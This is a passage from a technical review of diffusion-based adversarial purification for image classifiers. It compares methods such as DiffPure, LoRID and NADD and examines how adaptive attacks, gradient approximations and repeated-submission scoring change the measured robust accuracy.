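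Huang and colleagues call their attacks strong and adaptive, but their gradient attacks took only ten steps. On CIFAR-10, these attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy by less than two percentage points, while those in Li and colleagues' tests cut it by about half. Figures near 90% are therefore weak evidence of how well MANI-Pure would withstand a determined attacker.

### Many small passes instead of one large one

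Zollicoffer and colleagues leave the noise as it is and repeat the procedure. Their method, LoRID, adds a little noise, removes it, and repeats both steps on the result. One of their CIFAR-10 settings uses 24 loops of 20 steps each.

The argument for looping uses a bound on the distance between the purified and the clean image. For Gaussian data with a variance of one, even a perfect denoiser makes an error of 1 − α per pass. This error is 0.90 for a single pass of 480 steps, but only 0.0058 for a pass of 20 steps, so 24 of the shorter passes add up to at most 0.14. By this bound, looping looks far better for the same number of denoising steps.

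The comparison is less fair than it seems, because early steps add very little noise. A single pass of 110 steps, close to DiffPure's usual setting, adds about as much noise variance as all 24 loops together and has an error of 0.12. If every step added the same amount of noise, looping would make the bound slightly worse. The bound therefore mainly shows that less noise does less damage. It also still includes the full length of the perturbation.

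The earlier Gaussian model of compression gives a better reason for looping. Along a direction in which images have variance C, each pass multiplies the perturbation by C/(C + σ²).

| Procedure | Share kept where C = 1 (broad shapes) | Share kept where C = 0.01 (narrow directions) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of 480 steps | 10% | 0.1% |
| One pass of 110 steps | 88% | 6.7% |
| 24 loops of 20 steps | 87% | 0.002% |

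For the same total noise, looping preserves the broad shapes almost as well as a single pass and removes the perturbation in the narrow directions far more thoroughly. This selectivity comes from what the denoiser has learned about images. It does not help against a perturbation in the broad directions, which also keeps 87% of its length. A real denoiser makes mistakes, and these can accumulate over 24 loops.

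This setting had 84.20% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.02% for DiffPure. Its robust accuracy was 59.14% in the main results (54.14% in a summary table in the same paper), compared with 46.88% for DiffPure. This was a proper adaptive attack because the attacker knew the number of loops and steps and computed exact gradients through all of them. On ImageNet, 30 loops of five steps reached 73.98% clean accuracy and 56.54% robust accuracy, but that attack used approximate gradients.

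Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a second kind of selectivity for very strong attacks. Before adding noise, they compressed the image with a Tucker decomposition, which keeps its main patterns and discards the rest. This raised robust accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04% at a perturbation budget of 32/255 but made no difference at the usual 8/255. The attackers knew the classifier but not the purifier, so the test does not cover adaptive attacks.

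### Heavy noise with a pull towards the input

Nguyen and colleagues go the other way and use far more noise than DiffPure. Their method, NADD, adds noise with σ = 16, about as much as it takes to hide a full-budget perturbation. On its own, the reverse process would then return an almost unrelated image. To preserve the class, NADD pulls the image back towards the input at each early reverse step:

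x ← x + (1 − w) · (denoising step) + w · (target − x).

The target is the input plus a short vector in a random direction. The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases and drops to zero once σ falls below 0.585, which is equivalent to t ≈ 0.17 on the usual schedule. The denoiser then works without the pull.

Nguyen and colleagues draw the target from a region around the input that they call a ring. The inner radius is meant to keep the output from returning to the attacked image, and the outer radius to keep it in the right class. The radii that worked best were at most about 1, whereas the longest permitted perturbation has length 1.74 even on the 0 to 1 scale. A short random vector is also nearly at right angles to the perturbation, so adding one to the input leaves almost all of the perturbation in the target.

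Their theorem provides little reassurance on this point. It bounds how far the image can drift from the input by the time the pull stops, but the input may be the attacked image. The guarantee that the image also stays some distance from the input applies only to inner radii below about 0.005 for a 38-step process, and it holds with a probability of about 0.5%.

In one of NADD's own tests, robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull toward the attacked image stayed on until the end, because the reverse process rebuilt the perturbation. The forward noise was as heavy as before, so even noise that hides a perturbation almost completely gives little protection if the attacked image guides the reverse process to the end. NADD has to run the last part of the reverse process without the pull to remove the perturbation that the pull has brought back.

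Robust accuracy still rose with more forward noise until σ reached 16, then declined, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heavy noise misleads attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. This explanation is closer to the view that robustness comes from randomness than to the view that it comes from contraction. More noise in the reverse steps also improved robustness to per-pixel attacks but somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

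On CIFAR-10, NADD reached 90.22% accuracy on clean images and 59.52% under projected gradient descent with 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. The reverse process has fewer than 40 steps, which made it possible to compute full gradients. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, was weaker and left accuracy at 71.09%, so 59.52% is the relevant figure. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.23% on clean images and 44.23% under AutoAttack, the only attack for which Nguyen and colleagues give ImageNet results. These attacks were adaptive in that they differentiated through the defence, but Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically around the added noise and the pull to future work.

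## Whether the argument survives an attacker who knows the defence

The contraction theorem applies to any distribution q of attacked images, including one produced by an attacker who knows the diffusion model, the classifier and the stopping time. Yet adaptive attacks have cut DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits a statistical distance that is already too large to protect the classifier.

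### An inequality that holds for every attack

It is tempting to say that the theorem describes naive attackers and fails for informed ones. The earlier bound on the loss of accuracy shows why this is wrong. It holds for every q, so it holds for the worst q that the perturbation budget allows:

max over q of (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) ≤ max over q of Σ π_y · TV(p_t*^y, q_t*^y).

The bound also holds when the score network is inaccurate. A purifier with a faulty network still applies the same random process to clean and attacked images, and the data-processing inequality covers any such process. If the right-hand side were 0.05, no attack could lower accuracy by more than five percentage points, however badly the network behaved on attacked images.

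The inequality does not cover an attacker who knows the random draws, as in the tests of Liu and colleagues. It also does not cover a purifier that uses the attacked image again after adding noise, because the perturbation can then bypass the noise.

For an ordinary purifier with secret random draws, the bound is too large to guarantee much robustness. At DiffPure's setting, the total variation between the noised versions of one image and its copy with a full-budget perturbation is within a millionth of 1, so the bound for that image allows almost any loss. How much loss occurs depends on what the attacker knows.

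The earlier Gaussian model shows how an attacker who knows the defence can defeat it. At t* = 0.1, purification keeps 90% of a perturbation along the broad directions, in which images vary a lot, and 8% along the narrow ones. Suppose that, without purification, the classifier fails after a perturbation of length 1 in some narrow direction or 2.5 in some broad one, and that the attacker is limited to a length of 3.48. An attacker who ignores the purifier uses the full length in the narrow direction, but only 0.28 reaches the classifier, so the attack fails. An attacker who accounts for the purifier chooses the broad direction, and the attack succeeds because 3.13 reaches the classifier. After the forward noise, the KL divergence between the clean image and its attacked copy is 52 in both cases.

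Plain noise without a diffusion model shows a similar contrast. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. One defence, GN-16, appears to add only Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 39.6% against attackers who did not know the defence and 12.1% against those who did, although the contraction theorem applies equally to both attacks. The test used just 60 pages, but the 95% intervals (28.3–51.3% and 5.0–20.0%) do not overlap.

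### The record on CIFAR-10

Researchers have tested DiffPure many times with the budget of 8/255 per pixel value. Lee and Kim (2023) and Li and colleagues (2024) followed the original 2022 tests with their own. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) then changed the scoring by giving each attacked image ten chances to fool the classifier. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025, revised February 2026) combined that scoring with corrected gradients. The most recent evaluation is *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026).

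| Evaluation | Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack on the bare classifier | one purification | 89.58% |
| Nie and colleagues | Square Attack, queries only | one purification | 85.42% |
| Nie and colleagues | identity gradient for the purifier | one purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | one purification | 70.64% |
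| Lee and Kim | projected gradient descent, shortened reverse process | one purification | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | projected gradient descent, full gradients | one purification | 45.83% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | selective attack | worst of ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradients | one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradients | worst of ten | 17.19% |
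| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, full gradients | majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | projected gradient descent, full gradients | one purification | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues | projected gradient descent, full gradients | average of 50 | 41.76% |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because each test used between 256 and 512 images, which gives each figure a standard error of two or three points. The tests also used different classifiers in some cases. In Lee and Kim's test, replacing WideResNet-28-10 with the larger WideResNet-70-16 raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 46.84% to 51.13%. The 22.66% figure for DiffHammer is the one Kassis and colleagues quote.

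### What better gradients changed

The fall in accuracy from 70.64% to about 45% came from better attacks, with the scoring unchanged. Nie and colleagues had computed their gradients with the adjoint method to save memory. They checked it on a one-dimensional Gaussian example with a known answer, where the error shrank as the solver took smaller steps. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 85.42%, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack, and they concluded from this that DiffPure's robustness did not come from misleading gradients. But the comparison shows only that attacks using the adjoint gradients worked better than an attack using none, and those gradients could still be far from correct.

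Lee and Kim showed that evaluations using adjoint gradients had overstated DiffPure's robustness. They replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a reverse process with fewer, larger steps, through which they could compute gradients directly. They used the surrogate only to find the perturbation, then tested that perturbation on the real defence. Under projected gradient descent, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The defence was the same in both tests, so the 27.5-point difference came from the weakness of the adjoint attack.

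The choice of attack also seemed to matter. With the better gradients, AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 63.60%, so Lee and Kim recommended projected gradient descent for testing purifiers. Du and colleagues later found almost no difference between the attacks when they used exact gradients and 20 random draws per step. Accuracy was 45.69% under the main component of AutoAttack and 43.53% under projected gradient descent. AutoAttack's weaker performance in Lee and Kim's tests may have come from how it interacted with approximate gradients.

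Li and colleagues computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding the network's intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Their 45.83% is one point below the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured with the same smaller classifier. They describe it as a large drop from 71.29% and 51.13%, but those two figures belong to the larger classifier. Their test of whether a longer attack would do better is more useful. Doubling the random draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%. Every full-gradient or surrogate result in the table with one purification lies between 43% and 48%, so this way of attacking seems close to its limit. A search that does not follow the averaged gradient might still do better.

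BPDA, the approximation that needs the least compute, uses the identity function's gradient in place of the purifier's. It is still a poor test of the defence. Du and colleagues found 80.39% robust accuracy with it, almost the same as in 2022. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the large changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images, which the identity function does not capture.

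Attacks with better gradients were especially effective against purifiers that use the attacked image during the reverse process. GDMP, which pulls each denoising step towards that image, scored 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim then varied the pull. Robust accuracy was 38.44% without it and 6.88% with a stronger pull based on structural similarity, although accuracy on clean images rose from 87.70% to 93.75%. The three versions had looked about equally robust under BPDA. The result fits the data-processing inequality well, because the inequality assumes that the perturbation can affect the output only through the noised image, and the pull gives it another route.

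The corrected figures also reverse a comparison that had made DiffPure attractive. In the original tests, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size, trained without extra data, by more than five points. In Lee and Kim's tests, such a classifier kept 66.01% accuracy under projected gradient descent, 19 points more than DiffPure. DiffPure held up much better against attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, probably the easier case for it because the perturbations are much shorter and the noise has less to mask. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% accuracy against these attacks, and Lee and Kim reported 79.45%. Du and colleagues found 70.00% for one purification and 77.65% for an average of 50 purifications.

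### Ten tries instead of one

A random purifier may classify the same attacked image correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next. Anyone who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one failure. If each purification fails independently with probability 10%, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

To keep the ten-try figure below 5%, the failure rate per purification would have to be about 0.5%.

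The contraction argument weakens in the same way. The KL divergence for ten independently noised copies of an image is ten times that for one copy, so the distance s between the two noised Gaussians grows by a factor of √10. If the total variation is 0.10 for one copy, it is about 0.31 for ten copies together, and the guaranteed limit on how much the attack can raise the failure rate goes from 10 percentage points to about 31.

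The calculation with 0.9¹⁰ applies to one image. The failure rate for a whole test set also depends on how failures are spread across images. If one image in ten always fails and the others never do, the failure rate is still 10% after ten tries. In one of Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, 46.3% of attacked images failed in some purifications and not in others. Robust accuracy was 58.3% with one purification per image and 40.4% with ten. (They print 41.7% and 59.6% as the robustness figures, but these make sense only as failure rates.) If every image had been equally likely to fail, with a failure rate of 41.7%, fewer than 1% of images would have survived all ten tries. So most of the failures are concentrated in certain images, but repetition still exposes many others.

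They also prove that testing each image once gives a biased estimate of the risk from repeated submission. Suppose an image survives each purification with probability 0.9. A single test scores it 1 if it survives and 0 if it fails, so the estimate averages 0.9, but the true chance of surviving ten tries is 0.35. They prove that an unbiased estimate exists only if the tester runs at least as many purifications as the attacker may try.

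*DiffHammer* also changes the usual attack by giving more weight to random draws that seem to share a weakness. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that the gradients for different draws often point in conflicting directions, so averaging over all of them helps with none. At a budget of 4/255, their attack lowered the average accuracy over purifications to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for ordinary projected gradient descent, and the worst-of-ten figure to 35.16%, compared with 41.02%.

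Kassis and colleagues argue that such refinements are unnecessary once the gradients are computed correctly. They trace errors in earlier full-gradient code to several causes, including too few random draws and rounding differences between the time steps used for purification and for the gradient. With their corrected code at 8/255, the ordinary attack reduced worst-of-ten accuracy to 17.19%, and *DiffHammer*'s selective attack reduced it to 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues dismiss the difference as random variation, but it is 18 of 256 images, more than twice the standard error, so the selective attack may have a real advantage under this scoring. Under majority voting, the two attacks differed by only three images.

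The corrected gradients did not push robust accuracy after a single purification below the lowest earlier result. Kassis and colleagues present their 48.05% as an improvement on the 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, but 62.11% matches the score of DiffPure with the specially retrained denoiser, and the ordinary version had scored 55.96%. Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps, which probably explains why their result is slightly higher than those of Lee and Kim and of Li and colleagues. The difference between about 45% and 17% therefore comes mainly from the scoring.

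### How much of the drop is chance

Worst-of-ten scores need their own baseline, because a random purifier also makes mistakes on clean images. In *DiffHammer*, DiffPure classified 90.98% of clean images correctly on average, but only 76.56% correctly in all ten purifications. Kassis and colleagues compare their 17.19% with a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which appears to be for single purifications, so the attack itself lowers accuracy by less than that comparison suggests.

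The count of ten is also too low. Kassis and colleagues describe purifying the image ten times at every step of the attack and stopping at the first error, so a 100-step attack can involve up to 1,000 purifications per image. If the attack had no effect and each purification failed once in a thousand, 63% of images would still fail at some point.

The results for BPDA suggest that the scoring rule matters in practice. BPDA leaves DiffPure with about 80% accuracy when each image is purified once at the end. Kassis and colleagues found 32.81% accuracy under worst-of-ten scoring and 72.27% under majority voting. BPDA has almost no useful gradient, so it can hardly have broken two thirds of the images under worst-of-ten scoring by finding good perturbations.

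Du and colleagues argue that recording the first failure during an attack exaggerates the attack's success, and that the tester should save the finished perturbation and purify it afresh. They applied this to *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier adaptive attack with a published robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. With fresh draws, robust accuracy was 55.49% for one purification and 61.57% for an average of 50. The same test of the adjoint method on 100 images gave 88.33%, so the attack behind the original 70.64% may have been even weaker than it appeared.

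A single fresh purification gives noisy results. Du and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same 60 images and obtained 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging over 50 purifications reduced the standard deviation from 5.4 percentage points to 1.7.

The appropriate score depends on the use. Wang, Fu and colleagues consider a login system, where the attacker needs only one success and the system blocks them after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues add spam filters, which often keep no record of earlier attempts. In both cases, chance failures matter, so a worst-case count is reasonable if the tester also reports it for clean images. But a worst-case count is a misleading measure of whether noise removes the perturbation, because it combines the perturbation's effect with errors the purifier would make anyway.

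### What a majority vote leaves

Kassis and colleagues propose replacing the single purification with a vote over several, which removes most of that unreliability. In a vote over ten runs, if each run has a 10% chance of failing, six or more fail in only about one vote in 7,000. If that chance is 60%, six or more fail in 63% of votes. Voting therefore protects images for which the attack usually fails, but not those for which it usually succeeds.

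With ten votes, DiffPure correctly classified 91.02% of clean images and 39.45% of images attacked using full gradients. Du and colleagues, using separate code and different images, averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications and found robust accuracies of 41.76% and 42.75% under their two attacks. Lee and Kim had already observed that averaging improves clean accuracy but barely changes robust accuracy. Because these results agree, roughly 40% is the most dependable figure for DiffPure's robust accuracy at this budget, at least against the attacks now available.

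It also limits the view of Liu and colleagues that robustness comes mainly from randomness. For about half of the images, a single perturbation, chosen before the defender draws the noise, turns a correct majority vote into a wrong one. These images therefore have weaknesses that persist across most noise draws. Purification with a vote still protects about four images in ten, whereas the undefended classifier gets none right under attack.

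On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under voting is lower. Kassis and colleagues report 29.69% for one of their classifiers under a majority vote of eight purifications, and 12.11% when a single misclassification among the eight counts as a failure. Du and colleagues found 22% for a ResNet-50 and 34% for a WideResNet-50-2 when they averaged over 50 purifications. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39% for the same two types of network.

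### Does the attack steer the score network?

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for these results. Their main theorem is that an adaptive attack "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process" and in effect changes the score network's parameters, so that the purifier itself produces adversarial images. They conclude that the attack targets the score network rather than the classifier. This differs from the usual account, which treats the purifier as a fixed filter that returns its input to the distribution of natural images.

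The proof starts from the average probability of a wrong label. Write M_y(x̂) for the probability that the classifier gives the true label y to a purified image x̂. For an input x,

Q(x) = ∫ [1 − M_y(end of path)] · p(path | x) d(path),

where a path is the whole sequence of images from noise to output. The input x appears only in the probability of each path. Differentiating with respect to x therefore seems to leave the classifier alone and to act only on the purifier's distribution of outputs.

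The proof then rewrites the same average in terms of the random draws ξ, which do not depend on x. In the earlier notation, where f_ξ is the purifier with its draws fixed and J is its Jacobian, the gradient becomes

∇Q(x) = −(average over ξ of Jᵀ ∇M_y(f_ξ(x))).

An attacker can estimate this by running the purifier several times and averaging the gradients, and the estimate gets more accurate with more runs.

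That much is correct, and it usefully shows that the ordinary averaged attack follows the right direction for raising the average failure rate, without extra terms tailored to diffusion. But it adds little to the fact that gradients pass through the purifier. The second formula contains the classifier's gradient ∇M_y as well as the purifier's Jacobian, so the attack exploits both. The classifier's gradient is missing from the first formula only because that formula describes the same change as a shift in probabilities. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Kassis and colleagues give them the subscript x to record that the network's behaviour depends on its input, which is true of any network.

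The proof also uses no property of diffusion models beyond smoothness. It works equally well for a "purifier" that only adds Gaussian noise to x. The attack then "reshapes the output distribution" by moving the centre of the Gaussian. This is the setting of randomized smoothing, in which no perturbation within the certified radius can change the majority label. Since the theorem also holds for a defence that provably works, it cannot show that diffusion purification fails. Showing that would require a bound on how far the attack can move the outputs within the budget, which the proof does not provide.

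The conclusions about DiffPure's weakness therefore rest on the accuracy measurements, which do not establish that the purified images are unnatural. Under the posterior formula of Xiao and colleagues, a perturbation can make even a perfect purifier return a realistic image of the wrong class. A robust accuracy of 40% could result from this or from an attack that exploits the network.

The best evidence that the purifier gives attackers something new to exploit comes from Lee and Kim, who put DiffPure in front of adversarially trained classifiers, which resist perturbations on their own. One classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy without purification, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. For another, the figures were 55.32%, 54.02% and 51.52%. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped, but their attack used adjoint gradients. Some of the loss must come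 from class information that the noise destroys in any image, but a purifier that only weakened perturbations should not lower a robust classifier's accuracy by eleven points.

### Smooth perturbations and the defenders' replies

*DiffBreak* reports its strongest result outside the 8/255 budget. Kassis and colleagues allowed smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, and limited them by a learned measure of visual difference (LPIPS) instead of a maximum change per pixel. Under a majority vote of 128 purifications, DiffPure kept 2.73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. On ImageNet it kept none. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, the CIFAR-10 figure was 0.78%.

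A low-frequency perturbation can survive the forward noise for the same reason that the class does. The test is not directly comparable with the others, because a smooth change that people overlook may exceed 8/255 in many pixels. Kassis and colleagues reply that their visual threshold comes from earlier studies of what people notice, and that Nie and colleagues also tested an attack without a per-pixel limit. Both points are fair, and a defence for real use would have to withstand such changes. *TARO* (2026), which proposes its own defence, confirms the weakness, reporting 0.0% robust accuracy under the low-frequency attack for both DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and one-step denoising. Its own purifier, which uses a diffusion model to help optimise the image, is substantially more robust in that test.

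Other replies focus on the per-pixel budget. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times, with little noise in the first passes and more in the last, and averaged ten such runs. This reached 55.82% under their surrogate attack, nine points above DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with Lee and Kim's protocol, so their 59.52% is comparable with DiffPure's 46.84%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training results. The overestimation may be a smaller problem than it was in 2023, since the two attacks gave similar results in Du and colleagues' tests.

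High scores for new purifiers have sometimes fallen on retesting. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the reverse process. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had left out the gradient through the guidance, the only connection between input and output. With that gradient included, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote, below DiffPure's.

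Hoang and colleagues' purifier avoids the problem of repeated submission because its noise samples never change, so an image that survives one attempt survives every later one. But its 69.08% was measured under a BPDA attack, so the comparable DiffPure figure is 81.40%, not 45.83%.

Kassis and colleagues suggest a purifier that changes its random process at inference in ways the attacker cannot observe. They warn that such a design could hide the gradient without removing the weakness. It would also abandon the adaptive tests' shared assumption that the attacker knows everything about the defence except, in most tests, the random draws.
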